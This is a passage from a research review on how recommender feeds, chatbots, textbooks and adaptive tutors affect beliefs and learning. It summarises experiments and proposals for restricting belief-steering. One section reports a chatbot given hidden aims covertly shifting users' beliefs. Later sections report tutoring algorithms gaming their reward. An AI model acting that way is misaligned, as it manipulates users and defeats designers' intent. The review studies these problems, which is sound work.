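For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equal groups. The site could recommend only the films in the "recommendation" group. Surveys, which showed just the title and poster, asked about those films and about an "exposure-only" group. The control films were neither recommended nor included in the surveys. Asking someone about a film also reminds her that it exists, so the researchers used the exposure-only group to measure what a recommendation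 adds to that reminder.

Recommending films increased viewing quite a lot. Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the control group. Exposure alone raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by a further 1.8 points.

Recommendations changed users' beliefs much less. In the surveys, users guessed how many stars they would give each film and rated how sure they were. On average, recommending a film had no measurable effect on either answer. Effects appeared only for films that users had been unsure about. Even when a user was as unsure as the survey allowed, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved her guess only about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction.

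The before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect, because it left out users who were convinced enough by a recommendation to watch the film. Recommendations also made users much more likely to open a film's details page, and those who did changed their guesses more. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues conclude in a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), that recommendations shape beliefs, which then drive viewing, particularly among less experienced consumers.

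An average effect of zero doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind, but it makes it hard to defend the claim that choosing what people see always changes their beliefs meaningfully. We would also expect this pattern from the arithmetic, since someone who is already sure has little to learn from a recommendation. This may be a reason to take more care with beginners, and most of a tutor's users are beginners in the subject it teaches.

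### Switching a feed's algorithm off

People worry most about how feeds affect politics, and for years the best evidence was reassuring. During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some of these users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking, for up to three months. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

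Participants whose feeds were no longer ranked spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw uncivil language less often. The researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight measured outcomes changed noticeably. One of them was belief in false claims, which is closer to belief in the strict sense than most outcomes in these experiments.

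These results are hard to dismiss because the samples were large and the estimates precise. But the chronological feed changed several things at once. It showed people more untrustworthy content and less incivility, and these changes might have pushed people in opposite directions and cancelled out. People also used the platforms less, so they saw less content of every kind.

Leaving Facebook altogether has a clearer effect on what people know. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had users deactivate their accounts during the 2022 French presidential election. They became happier and knew less about politics. Political knowledge consists of true beliefs, so Facebook was influencing beliefs, in a way most people would presumably welcome. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything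 else on the site.

### Switching it on

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used ranked feeds for years. If a ranked feed changes people's beliefs early on and the change lasts, an experiment that turns the feed off later will not detect that change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. About a quarter of the 4,965 American participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

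Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched (41% versus 33%). A combined index of views on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile if opinions follow a bell curve.

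Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by less than 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this part of the experiment included about three times as many people. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm started following conservative activists, and would still see posts from those accounts after it was turned off. When the researchers checked what these users' chronological feeds would contain, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

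The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen a chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older and more educated, though the asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for differences like these. But they may also differ in ways the survey missed, such as how much control they want over what they read, and so might react differently to the same posts. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing their views, although the sample was too small to be sure.

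The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted this result. Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like these depend on the platform owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research that found a tilt towards right-wing content on Twitter in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system that selected posts only for popularity might have favoured one side unintentionally. If so, the feed's influence wasn't neutral, even though it was the accidental kind that the strict view assumes is mostly harmless.

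### Changing the mix of posts and videos

Swapping one whole feed for another doesn't show which posts matter. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted posts that express partisan animosity. They wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people opened it, without the company's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

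In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days. It left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds, cutting their exposure to such posts by 91%, and added flagged posts to others' feeds, raising their exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are quite uncertain, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of rising hostility between the parties in America, but that trend is slow, at roughly 0.7 degrees a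 year.

Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the final survey found no lasting difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so most of this influence was covert, whether the extension increased or reduced the hostile posts they saw.

Someone who feels colder towards Republicans may also have come to believe worse things about them, but the feeling thermometer measures only warmth.

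For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. Balanced lists had two videos from each side, while slanted lists had three from the same side as the video that had just ended.

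Slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals picked by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives picked by 12 points. Opinions about the policies, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment.

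This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's suggestions radicalise most people in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about how much selection can change beliefs. Each person made four choices, so a difference of 12 percentage points is about half a video per person, and the sessions averaged 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments typically last under two minutes and can still find effects. But many of those experiments compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, which is a bigger contrast than half a video.

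The opening video, which participants couldn't choose, had a clearer effect. When slanted lists followed, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The researchers found no discernible difference when the lists were balanced. That fits the example of the ten findings, where the rest of the evidence brought the reader back to her original view.

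In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level. However, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, for instance about automation or the effects on businesses. Someone can learn how a higher minimum wage affects small firms without changing her mind about whether to raise it. What she learned would not show up in a survey of political attitudes, so null results about attitudes are not enough to show that feeds don't change beliefs.

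### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length of the change | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | Political attitudes, polarisation | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | Seven weeks | Views on policy and news | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | Seven weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 SD more conservative |
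| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | Seven days | Warmth to other party (0–100) | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | Seven days | Warmth to other party (0–100) | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video suggestions | About 23 minutes | Policy views (0–1) | Mostly none, 0.03 and 0.05 in two groups |
| Aridor and colleagues | Film recommended | Between two surveys | Expected star rating | None on average |

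A week of altered posts had an effect and three months without ranking didn't, so duration alone can't explain the pattern. Whether the change exposes people to something new seems to matter more. Switching an algorithm on shows people accounts they haven't seen before, but they keep their existing accounts and opinions when it is switched off.

The results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Seven weeks of a different feed didn't change party loyalty, which is often part of a person's identity, but it did change opinions about a recent criminal investigation, which are less settled. The film experiment similarly found effects only where people had been unsure. However, Piccardi and colleagues did shift feelings about the other party, which are usually hard to change, perhaps because they changed the posts most likely to affect those feelings.

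Some effects last longer than others. Anger in the feed had gone by the final survey, but a decision to follow an activist keeps affecting what the user sees until they unfollow the account. None of these experiments tracked people for years, so nobody knows whether the small shifts add up, level off or disappear.

Experiments on individual users can't capture every effect of ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents straight after reading posts chosen by engagement ranking than after reading chronological ones. The paper points out that ranking may also change what people write. If angry posts get more attention, people may post more of them, and users with chronological feeds will see them too. Comparing two groups of users would then miss much of the effect,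 because both groups would be reading angrier posts.

The evidence supports the claim that feeds can change what people believe, but not that they always do. Where researchers found effects on political views, the effects were small for each person, far from the drastic changes in clicking habits that simulated users in earlier sections showed after eight posts. A shift of 0.12 SD could still matter on a platform with a very large audience, especially if it moves most of the people it affects in the same direction.

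### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among things other people have made, a chatbot can write something for the person using it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 adults in America and Britain to discuss an everyday problem, on a topic such as careers, money or health, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges.

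The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim for most participants. Some aims were harmful, such as getting the person to spend more or to rely on the chatbot instead of friends. Others were benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. Beliefs moved an average of 5.8 points toward the hidden aim, compared with 1.4 points when there was none, a difference of about 0.2 SD.

Chatbots with harmful aims moved participants by about 10 points, while those with benign aims produced no reliable change. Shen and colleagues suggest that participants already leaned towards the benign statements, which left little room to move, so the difference doesn't show that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice. Giving the chatbot a profile of the participant made hardly any difference, with shifts of 10.4 points with a profile and 9.7 without.

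The researchers gave the chatbot its hidden aims, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would develop such aims through training. They also measured beliefs right after the conversation, and some of the change may not have lasted. But ten points is a large change for one short conversation. Some tutoring programs now include chatbots, so they can influence students through what they write as well as through the exercises they choose.

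### What textbooks do to political beliefs

Schools also choose what people see, and they do it for years. The best-known evidence that this changes beliefs comes from China, where provinces introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used the difference in timing to separate the effect of the books from differences between provinces and between age groups. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old curriculum and some the new.

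Students who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views of democracy had changed too. These changes largely matched the aims of the reform stated in government documents. The evidence on whether students also behaved differently was mixed.

Peking University students are an elite group, and some may have been repeating the answers that had earned them marks. Even so, the study suggests that lessons can shape opinions well beyond the facts tested in an exam. It also fits the pattern in the feed experiments, because teenagers studying a political subject for the first time probably have fewer settled views than adults in an election year.

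We can't assume this result applies to adaptive tutors. The Chinese reform changed the content of the textbooks, and teachers and exams reinforced it. Adaptive sequencing usually changes only the order and difficulty of existing material. Two students who take different routes through algebra should end up with the same beliefs about equations, but in history their beliefs might differ. Suppose a tutor lets quick students skip ahead once they can explain one side's account of a war, and gives slower students extra readings that happen to include the other side's account. The quick students would then be in the same position as the reader who saw three findings out of ten, even though nobody intended it.

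No large experiment seems to have tested whether taking different routes through the same history or civics material changes what students believe about the events. Such an experiment would need to assign the routes at random and then ask students about their beliefs. Trials of tutors nearly always measure test scores instead.

### What the difficulty of exercises tells students about themselves

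An adaptive mathematics tutor may change what a student believes about her own ability as well as what she believes about mathematics. Her results are evidence of her ability, and the tutor chooses the exercises that produce those results.

Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to be strong, getting 80% of ordinary problems right, or average, getting 50% right. She starts well, so the tutor gives her harder problems without telling her they are harder, and she gets six out of ten right. If she assumes these are ordinary problems, her score is about 2.3 times as likely for an average student as for a strong one. Her confidence that she is strong should therefore fall from 50% to 30%, even though she is seeing harder problems only because she did well.

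The opposite can happen to a struggling student. If the tutor gives her easy problems and she gets nine out of ten right, the same reasoning would make her 96% sure that she is strong. Both students treat selected problems as a fair sample, as the reader did with the three selected findings. Labeling each problem's difficulty would correct this mistake, but it might also discourage the second student.

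There is little evidence on whether real students reason this way. In *The influence of experiencing success in math*, Jansen and colleagues (2013) studied 207 primary school children. Some practised for six weeks with a program that adjusted its problems to keep each child near a chosen success rate, which varied between groups. Children's opinions of their own mathematical ability improved only slightly, and their anxiety about mathematics fell by about the same amount in every group, including the one that didn't use the program.

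That is mildly reassuring, but six weeks of practice is short compared with the years in which children decide whether they are "maths people". In a fuller test, researchers would give students the same adaptive problems, tell only half of them how difficult the problems are, and at the end of the year ask both groups how good they think they are at maths.

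## Does adaptive sequencing improve learning?

Schools buy tutors mostly to raise test scores, and adaptation is only one of the ways a tutor might do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils score 50% on a test without a tutor, 60% with a tutor that picks exercises at random, 65% with one that follows a good fixed order, and 67% with one that adapts to each pupil. The adaptive tutor's seller could truthfully say that it raises scores by 17 points, or by 7 points over random practice. But if the tutor could no longer adapt, the school could switch to the fixed order and lose only 2 points.

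Only the comparison with a good fixed order isolates what adaptation adds, but many of the most impressive results in this field come from the other two comparisons.

### Trials of whole tutoring programmes

Some of the largest gains appear when researchers compare students who have a tutor with students who don't. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2016) evaluated an after-school programme in urban India built around Mindspark, an adaptive tutor. The students were several grades behind their class level. Over four and a half months, being offered a place raised Hindi scores by 0.22 standard deviations and maths scores by 0.36. The maths gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile.

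The programme gave students extra study time as well as adaptive software. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that such programmes usually combine several components and often add study time, so earlier studies could not attribute the gains to individualised teaching. The combination may still be worthwhile. According to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, Mindspark served more than 266,000 students in Indian government schools in 2024–25.

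Chung and colleagues survey earlier trials and identify two large ones as most similar to their own in Taipei. In one, British secondary pupils who used a platform called Eedi did better on tests than pupils who had their usual lessons. The other tested an adaptive program called Doodle with about 1,900 children aged 10 to 12 in Belize, and found that it improved their English but had no significant effect on their maths. Both trials compared a whole platform with existing teaching, so neither shows what the order of exercises contributed.

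Trials of tutor access published in 2026 had mixed results. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reported some of the most positive.

### What earlier sequencing experiments found

Researchers have tested computer-chosen teaching sequences on students since the 1960s. Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025), in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education*, summarise a review of experiments that compared learned policies with other ways of ordering material. In 21 of 36 studies, at least one learned policy did significantly better than every alternative. (Elsewhere the review counts 41 studies, but 21 is more than half either way.)

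Just over half of those successes came from flashcard-style tasks, such as learning foreign vocabulary, where learned policies won in 11 of 14 studies. Psychologists know a lot about this kind of learning, including that people remember a word better if they see it several times with gaps in between. A 1972 program for teaching German words therefore treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a temporarily learned word could become unlearned again. At each step, the program chose the word most likely to become permanently learned. Programs that used an older model, which ignored forgetting, repeatedly failed to beat the alternatives.

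Mathematics is harder to sequence, because what a student can learn next depends on what she already knows. A learned policy did not clearly win in any of the review's studies of connected material like this. Psychology offers no general rule for ordering connected topics, and a model may need a lot of data to learn the order. Also, most of these studies were of basic school maths, which the pupils were presumably learning from their teachers at the same time.

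Results also depend on what the learned policy is compared with. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit, either overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random order or with other policies that had not been shown to work well. Of the 17 studies that found no benefit, only 6 limited their comparisons in this way. Random order isn't always bad, since shuffling flashcards spaces out the repetitions quite well. But some researchers included sequences designed to teach badly, to check whether order mattered at all. Learned policies also succeeded less often in classrooms than in laboratories. They did significantly better overall in only 3 of 15 classroom studies, though they helped weaker students in 4 others.

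Eight of the studies tabulated in the survey by Chung and colleagues measured test scores and compared an adaptive policy with a fixed rule, such as a human expert's order or steadily rising difficulty. Two found a significant gain, one had mixed results, and five found no significant effect.

Four of the five null results came from trials with fewer than 100 students, which would usually miss an improvement as small as 0.15 SD. A trial that splits 100 students evenly has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.56 SD. It would need roughly 1,400 students to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 SD.

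Riedmann and colleagues ran a five-week trial in which 56 German primary school pupils practised reading with an app where a cartoon owl responded to mistakes. In one version, a learned policy decided whether the owl gave encouragement, a hint or the answer. In the other, the owl followed a schedule written by educational psychologists. Both versions used the same exercises in the same order, so the trial tested adaptive feedback, not adaptive sequencing. Both groups improved from about the 36th percentile to the 52nd, with no significant difference between them. The policy was still changing when the trial ended, after learning from an average of 544 mistakes per child. It may have needed more data, but schools have limited time for collecting it.

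### A short course at Amazon

Carroll and colleagues' example of a program that orders maths exercises comes from *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020). In the study, nearly 2,000 Amazon employees enrolled in an online introduction to linear algebra that took at most 90 minutes. The course covered three skills, with a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question for each. Everyone took the same six-question test before and after.

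The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions:

- In the adaptive version (1,830 people), software chose each activity and decided when to give the final test.
- In the linear version (91 people), everyone did all twelve activities in an order set by an instructional designer.
- In the self-directed version (66 people), learners chose for themselves.

The software started with no data about real learners and improved as people took the course. Its total reward for one learner was R = 1 + G − 0.2H, where G is the number of test questions she got wrong at first and right at the end, and H is the number of activities she did. If she improved on three questions, the reward was 1 + 3 − 0.8 = 3.2 after four activities, but 1 + 3 − 2.4 = 1.6 after all twelve. An extra activity was worth assigning only if it would raise her expected improvement by at least a fifth of a question.

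As the software learned, it assigned fewer activities. Early learners got up to about ten on average and later ones about four, with no drop in how much they improved. Learners got about 0.6 fewer activities for each question they had answered correctly on the first test. The adaptive group improved significantly more than the linear group despite doing significantly fewer activities, and about as many of them finished.

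Compared with the self-directed group, the adaptive group improved by about the same amount but was less likely to drop out. Bassen and colleagues suggest that the self-directed group's results may look good partly because its less motivated members had left. (Chung and colleagues list the study as showing a significant gain over self-directed learning, but the significant gain was over the linear course.)

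This is good evidence that software can shorten a course without making it worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the adaptive version also let people skip most of the material. Someone who completes twelve activities, including several on things she already knows, may be tired or bored by the final test. The experiment didn't include a fixed course of the four most useful activities, which might have done just as well.

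The test came immediately after the course and repeated the same six questions, so the software may also have learned which activities help with those questions. Some later learners felt the course had given them too little, and one asked, "were there only two short videos?" A test several weeks later would show whether people remembered less from the shorter course.

### Five months of Python in Taipei

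Chung and colleagues ran a much longer trial with a clearer comparison. In 2025, 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei enrolled in a Python course that lasted about five months. All of them watched the same recorded lectures, drew on the same bank of problems and could ask the same chatbot for help. The researchers randomly assigned half to an adaptive sequence of problems and half to a fixed sequence, which went from easy to hard within each of the ten modules.

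Students in both groups had to solve each problem before moving on, and had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in every module. The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam, taken without devices and marked by outside graders. Students had a reason to try, because passing earned them a certificate they could use in university applications.

Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher (95% CI about 0.02 to 0.28), after adjusting for school and background. The difference was about 3.5 marks out of 100, on an exam where the fixed-sequence group averaged about 32.

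Chung and colleagues say this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. To get this range, they divided 0.15 by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing school systems gain in a year. Those yearly gains come from different tests of different skills, so the marks are probably a better guide to the size of the effect. Still, the improvement took no extra lesson time and no extra work from teachers.

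Nearly all of the benefit seems to have gone to beginners, who gained 0.215 SD. The estimate for students who already knew some Python was close to zero (0.008 SD). This makes sense if a fixed sequence suits the average student and leaves slower learners behind. But the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), so the trial is stronger evidence that beginners benefited than that experienced students didn't.

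### The students left out

The main analysis leaves out 277 of the 1,047 students. Of these, 94 dropped out or missed the exam, and the researchers removed another 29 for suspected cheating in one classroom. They had preregistered both rules. The two groups lost almost identical shares of their students (26.7% and 26.2%), so the losses are less likely to have caused the result.

The other 154 were final-year students. The researchers excluded them because technical delays kept the adaptive software from working until a month into their course, which was about halfway through its faster timetable. Including these students reduces the effect to about 0.11 SD, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

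Leaving out students who spent half the course without adaptive sequencing is reasonable, but the problem came to light during the trial, and whether the result is significant depends on whether those students are excluded. Chung and colleagues report both analyses, and both favor adaptive sequencing. It probably helped, but one trial can't establish by how much.

### Better matched, or just harder?

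The adaptive sequence also gave students harder problems on average than the fixed one did. If harder problems teach more, a school could get the same benefit by making the fixed sequence harder.

The researchers' simulations make this possibility hard to dismiss. They ran several sequencing methods on simulated students, with difficulty numbered from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The score uses their own formula to measure how well the difficulty suited each student.

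| Method | Score | Average difficulty for fast learners | Average difficulty for slow learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.578 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive, planning ahead | 0.942 | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Adaptive, greedy | 0.931 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| Adaptive, knowing each student's true state | 0.982 | 2.80 | 2.27 |

The planning method is the kind of software that the researchers used in the schools. In the simulation, it gave fast and slow learners almost the same difficulty, while a method that knew the truth about each student went noticeably easier on slow learners. The fixed sequence, by contrast, set nine easy problems out of fifteen. Most of the gap between them was therefore a gap between hard and easy, with only a little fine-tuning to the individual. The real difference in difficulty was smaller, in part because every student had to do some problems at each of the higher levels.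 (The simulation also suggests that planning ahead adds very little to a greedy choice, although the trial did not compare the two.)

Chung and colleagues try to rule out this explanation with data from an earlier pilot, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. Harder problems didn't significantly improve exam scores, and seemed to help mainly students who already knew Python. But the analysis covers only 28 students, too few to estimate the effect of difficulty precisely. For students without prior Python, it estimates a gain of 0.27 SD for each extra level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.25. If that estimate were right, raising the difficulty by just over half a level would produce the whole effect of the Taipei trial.

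A future trial could answthis question by pairing students. The software would choose problems for the first student in each pair, and the second would get the same problems in the same order. Both would face equally hard problems, but only the first student's sequence would respond to her own progress. Any difference in exam scores between the first students and the second students would come from adaptation.

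### Engagement as a route to learning

Chung and colleagues think adaptive sequencing worked by keeping students engaged. Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive sequence spent more time and made about 77 more attempts. Homework typically required 15 problems in each of ten modules, so this is roughly half an extra attempt per problem. These students also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, as scored by a language model, and asked more often for explanations and less often for answers. The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of three teaching styles, such as acting as a "learning buddy", and found no meaningful difference in exam scores.

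They tested this explanation with mediation analysis. They estimated how much the adaptive sequence increased students' time on the platform and how much higher students scored for each extra hour, then multiplied the two. The result was 0.19 SD for time, and the same calculation for attempts gave 0.15 SD. Each is about as large as the whole effect of the sequence, so almost none of the effect is left for other explanations.

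However, the researchers randomly assigned the sequence but not the effort. A keen student may work longer and also score higher for other reasons, such as reading about Python at home. The analysis would then attribute the effect of her keenness to time on the platform. Chung and colleagues calculate that the mediated effect would vanish if unmeasured influences on effort and on scores had a correlation of about 0.3, which isn't especially high. They say that the estimates are not necessarily causal.

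The measure of engagement may also partly reflect how hard the problems were. Students couldn't move on until they got an answer right, so a harder problem would usually take more time and more attempts even if they were no more interested in it.

Evidence from India suggests that more practice doesn't always lead to more learning. De Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Independent Practice?*, studied 4,461 pupils who used maths software at private schools in seven cities. Half, chosen at random, had to complete practice exercises before they could start the next topic. After six months, the extra practice had made no difference to their maths scores, and the estimate was precise. In government schools in Rajasthan, however, J-PAL reports that pupils learned more the longer they spent on Mindspark. The two findings are compatible if compulsory practice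 does less good than practice at the right level, or if keener pupils chose to spend longer on Mindspark.

Time spent is also something a feed may be designed to increase. In Taipei, it rose as a side effect, because the software was rewarded for matching problems to the student. If designers had rewarded the tutor for time itself, it could have kept students at their screens with slow problems that taught them little.

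### Matching exercises to a pupil's level in India

*Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2023) reports a trial that separates personalisation from the rest of the tutor better than most trials do. The 1,528 pupils, in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government "model" schools in Rajasthan, India, all used the same adaptive maths software. For a randomly chosen control group, the researchers restricted the software to exercises for each pupil's official grade. The other pupils could use exercises that suited their actual performance, which for a struggling seventh-grader might mean work from several grades earlier.

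De Barros and Ganimian found no average effect on maths scores after nine months. But pupils who started out weak gained 0.22 SD relative to similar pupils in the control group. This suggests the rest gained little or nothing, perhaps because work for their own grade already suited them.

The result may not carry over from model schools to ordinary ones. Brookings' *Does instructing students at the right level truly drive the impacts* points out that the gaps between pupils' knowledge and grade-level standards are probably smaller in model schools. Three-quarters of India's eighth-graders have not mastered the basic maths expected of a fourth-grader, so personalisation might do more good in ordinary schools.

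The trial also does not show whether weaker pupils needed software that adapted to their progress or just easier work. The registered plan in *Do Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?* (de Barros, Ganimian and Muralidharan, 2024) included two more versions of the software, one partly personalised and one simply remedial. Comparing the remedial version with the fully personalised one would help to answer this question. If both worked equally well, a school could test its pupils once at the start of the year and give each a suitable fixed course.

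*Remedying Education with Personalized Learning* (Kumar and Mehra, 2016) reports an experiment with personalised homework at residential schools in Hyderabad, India, where pupils first learned each topic in an ordinary class. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the work as evidence that personalised tutoring improves performance and retention.

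The table below compares the main trials that held most of the teaching constant.

| Trial | Learners | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassen and colleagues | Amazon employees | Adaptive choice of activities against all twelve in a fixed order | Larger gains from fewer activities |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 high school students | Adaptive against fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD higher, 0.215 SD for beginners |
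| de Barros and Ganimian | 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 | Exercises at the pupil's level against exercises for her grade | No average effect, 0.22 SD for weak pupils |
| Riedmann and colleagues | 56 primary pupils | Learned against expert-written feedback | No significant difference |

In both Taipei and Rajasthan, the students who knew least at the start gained about a fifth of a standard deviation, while researchers detected little gain among the others. A school that replaced adaptive sequencing with a good fixed order would therefore probably see slightly less learning on average, with the largest loss among its weakest students.

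### When the reward favours the wrong lesson

A tutor can also learn to earn a high reward without teaching well. Chung and colleagues saw this in an algorithm they trained for comparison with their own. They gave it the same reward for matching difficulty to the student, along with a penalty meant to stop it from starting with problems that were too hard. It learned to set the hardest problems every time.

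They fixed this by extending the penalty to the first three problems. The penalty for a very hard problem was now 3 points if it came first, about 1.3 if it came second, and about 0.3 if it came third. The algorithm then ordered problems more sensibly, but only because someone had checked its choices and knew that a beginner shouldn't start with the hardest problem.

Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, gives a similar example with a simulated student. At each step, a tutor could teach, set a quiz or review old material. It lost one point per step, gained one for a correct quiz answer, lost a fifth of a point for a wrong one, and received 500 points when the student mastered everything. A correctly answered quiz therefore left the tutor's score unchanged, while a lesson or a review lowered it by one point.

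The tutor learned to bring a simulated student to full mastery in 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. It also learned to choose quizzes 36% to 39% of the time, instead of a third, and reviews only about 30% of the time. Hallmark attributes this partly to the simulated student never forgetting anything, which meant reviewing had no special value. Real students do forget, so the same policy might give them quick mastery that fades within weeks.

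The example is a useful illustration that involved no real students, but Hallmark's description of the policy as "quiz-dominant" is too strong. The tutor set about ten quizzes over 26 steps, and an even split would give about nine. The comparison with other methods is also questionable, because a tutor that chose at random took exactly as many steps as the fixed cycle in every run, which is hard to explain if its choices were really random.

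A more basic solution is to reward the tutor for what students remember later. Zhai and colleagues designed a language tutor that is rewarded for both new learning and retention of old material. It also accounts for the chance that a learner will give up, since she may quit if the tutor pushes too hard or get bored if it repeats easy words. On 23 million records from 33,700 learners, it did better than competing methods on course completion, final test scores and the share of the material covered.

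The language tutor's reward depends partly on the predicted chance that someone will keep going, which is close to what many feeds try to increase. The reward also counts learning and remembering, which should limit how much the tutor can gain just by being pleasant. But the results come from past learners' records, so a live trial could produce different ones. Such a trial would need to test people some months after the course, including those who had stopped using the tutor.

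## Would a ban stop these systems from working?

A ban on steering people's beliefs could mean at least three different rules:

- An effect ban: the system must not change what anyone believes.
- A general incentive ban: the system must not gain anything by changing what people believe, though it may change their beliefs by accident.
- A selective incentive ban: the system must not gain by changing certain listed beliefs, such as political opinions, but may gain by changing others.

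An effect ban would end tutoring, because students can't learn algebra without changing some of their beliefs about equations. It would do almost as much damage to news feeds, which could only tell readers what they already knew. Hardly anyone in this debate wants that. As Krueger and colleagues point out, removing a system's incentive to do something is different from prohibiting it, and the best-known designs remove incentives. How much an incentive ban would limit these systems depends on how those designs work and which beliefs the ban covers.

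### Rewarding clicks from the user as she was

An ordinary feed is rewarded for real clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the feed for the clicks this model predicts instead.

For the toy user from the first section, three scandal videos get more expected clicks than three cooking videos (1.8 versus 1.5) because the first scandal video raises her chance of clicking on the other two from 40% to 70%. If the feed is rewarded only for clicks she would have made with her original interests, the expected reward for the scandal videos falls to 1.2, below that for the cooking videos. The feed still has to find videos she would like, but changing her interests no longer increases its reward.

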